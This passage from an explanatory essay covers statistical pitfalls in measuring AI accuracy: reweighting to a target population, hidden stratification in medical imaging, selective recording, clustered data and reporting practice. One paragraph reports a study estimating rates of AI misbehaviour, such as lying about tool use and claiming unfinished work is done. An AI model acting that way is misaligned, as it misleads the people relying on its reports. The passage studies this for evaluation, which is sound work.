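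0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.51,

and the target accuracy is 0.8005 + 0.15 × 0.51 = 0.877. The reweighted log still gives 0.8905, which is 1.35 points too high. In a city with mostly lit streets it would be too low. If nobody knows how well lit the city is, the figure could be anywhere from 0.868 to 0.913.

Splitting the condition solves the problem if the log records the lighting. A difference that nobody has noticed, which medical researchers call *hidden stratification*, is harder to deal with. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a model for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed the errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain,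 the tube used to treat a collapsed lung. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected the model's performance on patients whom doctors had already treated. Untreated patients are in much more danger, and they are the ones a hospital would want the model to find.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways of finding such groups. Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test cases by subgroup, but they may leave some out. Someone can look through the errors for patterns, but the result depends on how well that person spots them. An algorithm can also group similar cases and pick out the groups with many errors. Simple clustering worked fairly well for the drains, which appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax cases in a low-error group and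 17% of those in a high-error group. Clustering found little in a collection of bone X-rays.

Nobody can test every subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, suggest focusing on those where a system is likely to do badly and mistakes would be dangerous. If a test has too few such cases, they recommend adding more of them instead of ten thousand more random ones. In one of their examples, an aggressive subtype makes up 5% of cases of a cancer, so a system that missed every case of that subtype and no others would still find 95% of the cancers.

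In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tried the algorithmic approach on 223,228 chest X-rays. They trained a classifier to recognise enlarged hearts, then sorted the 22,281 test images into 15 groups using the classifier's predictions and a general-purpose vision model's description of each image. Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across these groups, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and other illnesses.

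Part of this wider range comes from the method, which uses the classifier's own predictions to help define the groups. Some groups therefore consist largely of images that the classifier labelled as enlarged hearts. In the worst group, it recognised 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones, and no recorded fact explained why. This result is a useful warning about the classifier, but the group may not correspond to any particular kind of patient. Other groups are easier to interpret. In one that contained many men with a high body-mass index, the classifier found only 10% of the enlarged hearts.

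*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, an earlier study by the same team (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), found a more extreme group among photographs of skin lesions. The group contained 721 benign lesions and 17 malignant ones. The classifier labelled about 5% of them correctly, so it must have called nearly all the benign ones malignant.

The sorting doesn't need correct diagnoses, so a hospital could apply it to its own unlabelled images, see how common each group is there, and reweight the test results to match. This would correct only for the differences that the groups capture.

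### Selective use and selective recording

People often stop using a system where it works badly. A driver may switch the detector off on dark streets, and someone who has had bad answers in Swahili may ask the next question in English. The remaining cases are easier than the ones the system would otherwise have faced, so its accuracy looks too high.

Suppose drivers switch the detector off for half of their encounters on unlit streets in the rain at night. The log for rainy nights goes from equal numbers of lit and unlit cases to two lit cases for every unlit one, and the measured accuracy in that condition rises from 0.60 to 0.65. For a city where lit and unlit encounters are equally common on rainy nights, the reweighted figure is then 0.898 when it should be 0.8905. The company can correct this with weights if the log records the lighting, but not if drivers are reacting to something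 it doesn't record, such as glare on the windscreen. Switching the detector off at random within a condition wouldn't bias the estimate.

The city may also decide that it only needs to know how accurate the detector is while switched on. That is a legitimate target if the city's drivers behave like the company's, but it is little help in judging how safe it would be to leave the detector on all the time.

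Selective recording is a different problem, in which the system handles a case but the result may not reach the log. A miss can easily go unrecorded if the pedestrian steps back and nothing happens. Complaint records instead leave out most correct answers, because few people write in about them. The table shows what happens in both situations if the company reweights its log to the city's mix.

| What the log leaves out | Clear daylight | Rain | Rain at night | Estimate for the city |
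|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.980 | 0.850 | 0.600 | 0.8905 |
| Half of the misses | 0.990 | 0.919 | 0.750 | 0.936 |
| Half of the successes | 0.961 | 0.739 | 0.429 | 0.826 |

Weights can't repair either error, because they multiply every result in a condition by the same number. In the rain at night, the detector finds 120 of 200 pedestrians, an accuracy of 60%. If the log contains only 40 of the 80 misses, the accuracy appears to be 75%. A weight of 7.5 turns 120 and 40 into 900 and 300, which still gives 75%. The log would look the same if the detector really found 75% of pedestrians and every miss were recorded.

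The company therefore needs further assumptions or outside evidence. If it knew that it recorded half of its misses, it could count each one twice. It could also record more features and divide the cases more finely, but that works only if misses are as likely as successes to enter the log within each new group, which the company can't confirm from the log. A more reliable check is to save all the camera footage from randomly chosen hours and have people mark the pedestrians. Until then, if the company believes that it records between half and all of its misses, an estimate of 0.936 means a true figure between 0.8905 and 0.936.

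Public crash reports have this weakness too. American companies must report certain crashes of automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Lin and colleagues point out that companies differ in their access to information about crashes, that first reports may be incomplete or unverified, and that several reports can cover the same crash. A company whose cars constantly send back data will probably learn of more crashes than one that waits for customers to call, so its record will look worse. In the table, a company that recorded every miss would publish 0.8905, while a company with the same detector that recorded only half would publish 0.936.

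Reporting rules can also change. California has replaced its disengagement reports with broader requirements, so a change in the numbers between periods may come from the new rules. Lin and colleagues make a conceptual argument and don't estimate the size of any of these effects.

### Substitute data and drift

Outside evaluators rarely see a company's logs, so they have to use conversations from other sources. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested how well this works for OpenAI's models. They used WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models.

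Sheahan and Carroll repeated OpenAI's deployment simulation with five newer models, using about 100,000 of these conversations chosen at random. They compared the predicted rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with rates estimated from each model's real use.

The predictions were off by a factor of 3.6 on average, and 95% of them were within a factor of about 11. For something that happens in 10 of every 100,000 real replies, the prediction could be anywhere from about 1 to 110. The predictions are accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to show whether a rate has doubled. When the AI grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see, the average error rose only to a factor of 4.0.

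Model rankings based on WildChat agreed moderately well with rankings from real use. The agreement averaged 0.57 across the kinds of misbehaviour, on the scale used earlier for the vaccine surveys, where 1 means identical rankings.

It did much worse on six kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tools and claiming to have finished work that isn't done. These mostly concern *agentic* work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a task. Errors for these six were about 37 times as large as for the rest. WildChat contains little agentic work, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user. Weighting the conversations by topic might have reduced some of the other errors, but it can't make up for agentic work that is largely missing from the data.

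An evaluator with only WildChat would not know the size or direction of these errors. OpenAI could measure them because it had the private data, and it would have to repeat the comparison as people's habits change. Other companies would need to make the same comparison for their own models.

Even a company's own figures go out of date. Suppose a third of the city's cases occur from November to February, when conditions are 40% clear daylight, 30% rain and 30% rain at night. The detector's accuracy is 0.827 in those months and about 0.92 in the rest of the year. The yearly figure of 0.8905 is right for the full year but more than six points too high for the winter. The company can track each condition's share of cases every month without grading anything. Accuracy within each condition can also change, for example after a software update or as cameras wear, and the company has to grade a small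 new sample from each condition to detect this.

### Many cases from one user or site

Cases from the same night, patient or user tend to go right or wrong together. The *design effect*, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to Kish, gives the factor by which this increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between results in the same cluster. (This ρ is not Meng's data defect correlation.)

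Suppose the company tests 300 pedestrians in the rain at night, 30 on each of ten nights, and the correlation within a night is 0.1. The design effect is 3.9, so the 300 cases give about as much information as 77 independent ones, and the 95% margin of error is 10.9 points instead of the 5.5 it would be if all 300 were independent. Testing more pedestrians on the same ten nights cannot raise this effective sample size above 10/0.1 = 100. Testing one pedestrian on each of 300 nights would raise it to 300.

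Repeated answers to one prompt work the same way. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, four models answered 120 prompts five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers provided about as much information as 407 independent ones. This correction doesn't apply to comparisons between the four models, because they all answered the same prompts, which makes those comparisons more precise.

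There are two common ways to calculate an interval that allows for clusters. Miller recommends a clustered standard error. To calculate it, you subtract the overall accuracy from each result and add up the differences within each cluster. You then square these totals, add the squares together, take the square root and divide by the number of cases. If results in a cluster go wrong together, their differences add up instead of cancelling, which makes the standard error larger. The clustered standard error was 1.88 times as large as the unclustered one on MGSM, in which the same school mathematics questions appear in several languages, but only 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H.

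The other way is a bootstrap, which simulates repeated tests by drawing from the existing results. *ObGynLongBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical decisions based on patients' records, draws as many patients as there are in the data, with some appearing more than once and others not at all. It keeps all of each drawn patient's cases, calculates the accuracy, and repeats this many times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 95% of these accuracies. Drawing individual cases instead would break up the clusters and usually make the interval too narrow.

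Both methods need a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* cites a rule of thumb of about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that a Bayesian model that included the clusters did better than the standard methods in simulations with small sets of clustered questions.

Repeated cases can also bias the estimate. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* tested a stroke-detection program on 1,419 brain scans from 1,260 patients. The program found 59.2% of the strokes caused by a blocked artery when all scans were counted, but 53.6% when only each patient's first scan was counted. Allowing for the clustering of scans by patient hardly changed the interval around the 59.2% estimate, which ran from about 52% to 66% either way. The repeat scans had changed the mix of cases,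 perhaps by adding later scans on which the damage was easier to see, and a wider interval would not have corrected for that.

None of this is possible unless the records show which cases belong together. *Enhanced Esophageal Cancer Detection Using Spectrum‐Aided Vision Enhancer* could not allow for clusters because its images were not linked to individual patients. The review *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence for Dental Caries Detection* found that many studies treated several teeth or images from one person as independent.

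### What to publish with the figure

The table below shows what the company might publish after testing the detector on 10,000 logged cases. The intervals assume a correlation of 0.1 between cases from the same day or night.

| Condition | Cases | Days or nights | Detected | Accuracy (95% interval) | Share of log | Share of city | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 9,000 | 300 | 8,820 | 0.98 (0.974–0.986) | 90% | 60% | 0.667 |
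| Rain | 800 | 100 | 680 | 0.85 (0.818–0.882) | 8% | 25% | 3.125 |
| Rain at night | 200 | 40 | 120 | 0.60 (0.520–0.680) | 2% | 15% | 7.5 |

The estimate for the city is 0.8905, with an interval from 0.876 to 0.905. The company should add estimates for other plausible mixes, such as 0.8715 if rain at night makes up 20% of cases and clear daylight 55%. It should also say where the city's shares come from, when it collected the log, which version of the detector it tested, and which conditions or cases are missing. Readers from another city can use the counts to work out the figure for their own mix.

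Published results often lack even the basic breakdown. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found information on age groups for fewer than 19% of the devices and on race or ethnicity for fewer than 4%.

The report also needs to state which kind of accuracy the interval estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), recommends explicitly stating the statistical model behind a result. According to the news site ExecutiveGov, the publication distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on a broader population of similar questions. An interval calculated for the fixed set can be much too narrow for the broader population.

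*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from ten people's long-running conversations with an AI companion, is a good example of careful reporting. In a random sample of 1,169 messages, only 40, or 3.4%, depended on something from outside the current exchange. That was too few to study how AI systems handle such messages, so the researchers deliberately selected 364 more of them. Combining the two samples without weights would have given 404 out of 1,533, or 26%.

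Behnam and colleagues calculate rates only from the random sample, and write that the enriched one "supports conditional statements and no rates". They label each published case with its sample. They still average some comparisons over both samples, but also report those results for the random sample alone.

An average can also hide a failure. A method that looks only at the latest messages finds one that the reply needs in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of those where the needed message is far back. Searching for matching words finds one in about a quarter of cases in both groups, so it does worse overall but succeeds about eleven times as often when the needed message is far back.

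They were less careful with the interval for the 3.4%, which runs from 2.5% to 4.6%. It matches the formula for independent messages, but the messages come from ten people. Two of them wrote or received 73% of all the messages, and three had no message in either sample that needed the past. The uncertainty is much larger for users of AI companions in general.

Someone who has to rely on an accuracy figure can ask:

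- Who or what decided which cases entered the record, and could that depend on whether the system got them right?
- Do the shares in the target mix count the same thing as the test, or do they count hours, users or something else?
- Which cases have the largest weights, and how many separate nights, patients or users do they come from?
- What share of the target has no tests at all?
- Who holds the data that could show the figure to be wrong? Lin and colleagues note that the operator of a system often has the best evidence about it and also an interest in the result.
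- How far would the mix have to move to change the decision? If the city requires an accuracy of 0.88, the detector passes with 0.8905, but it would fail if just 2.8 points of weight moved from clear daylight to rain at night.
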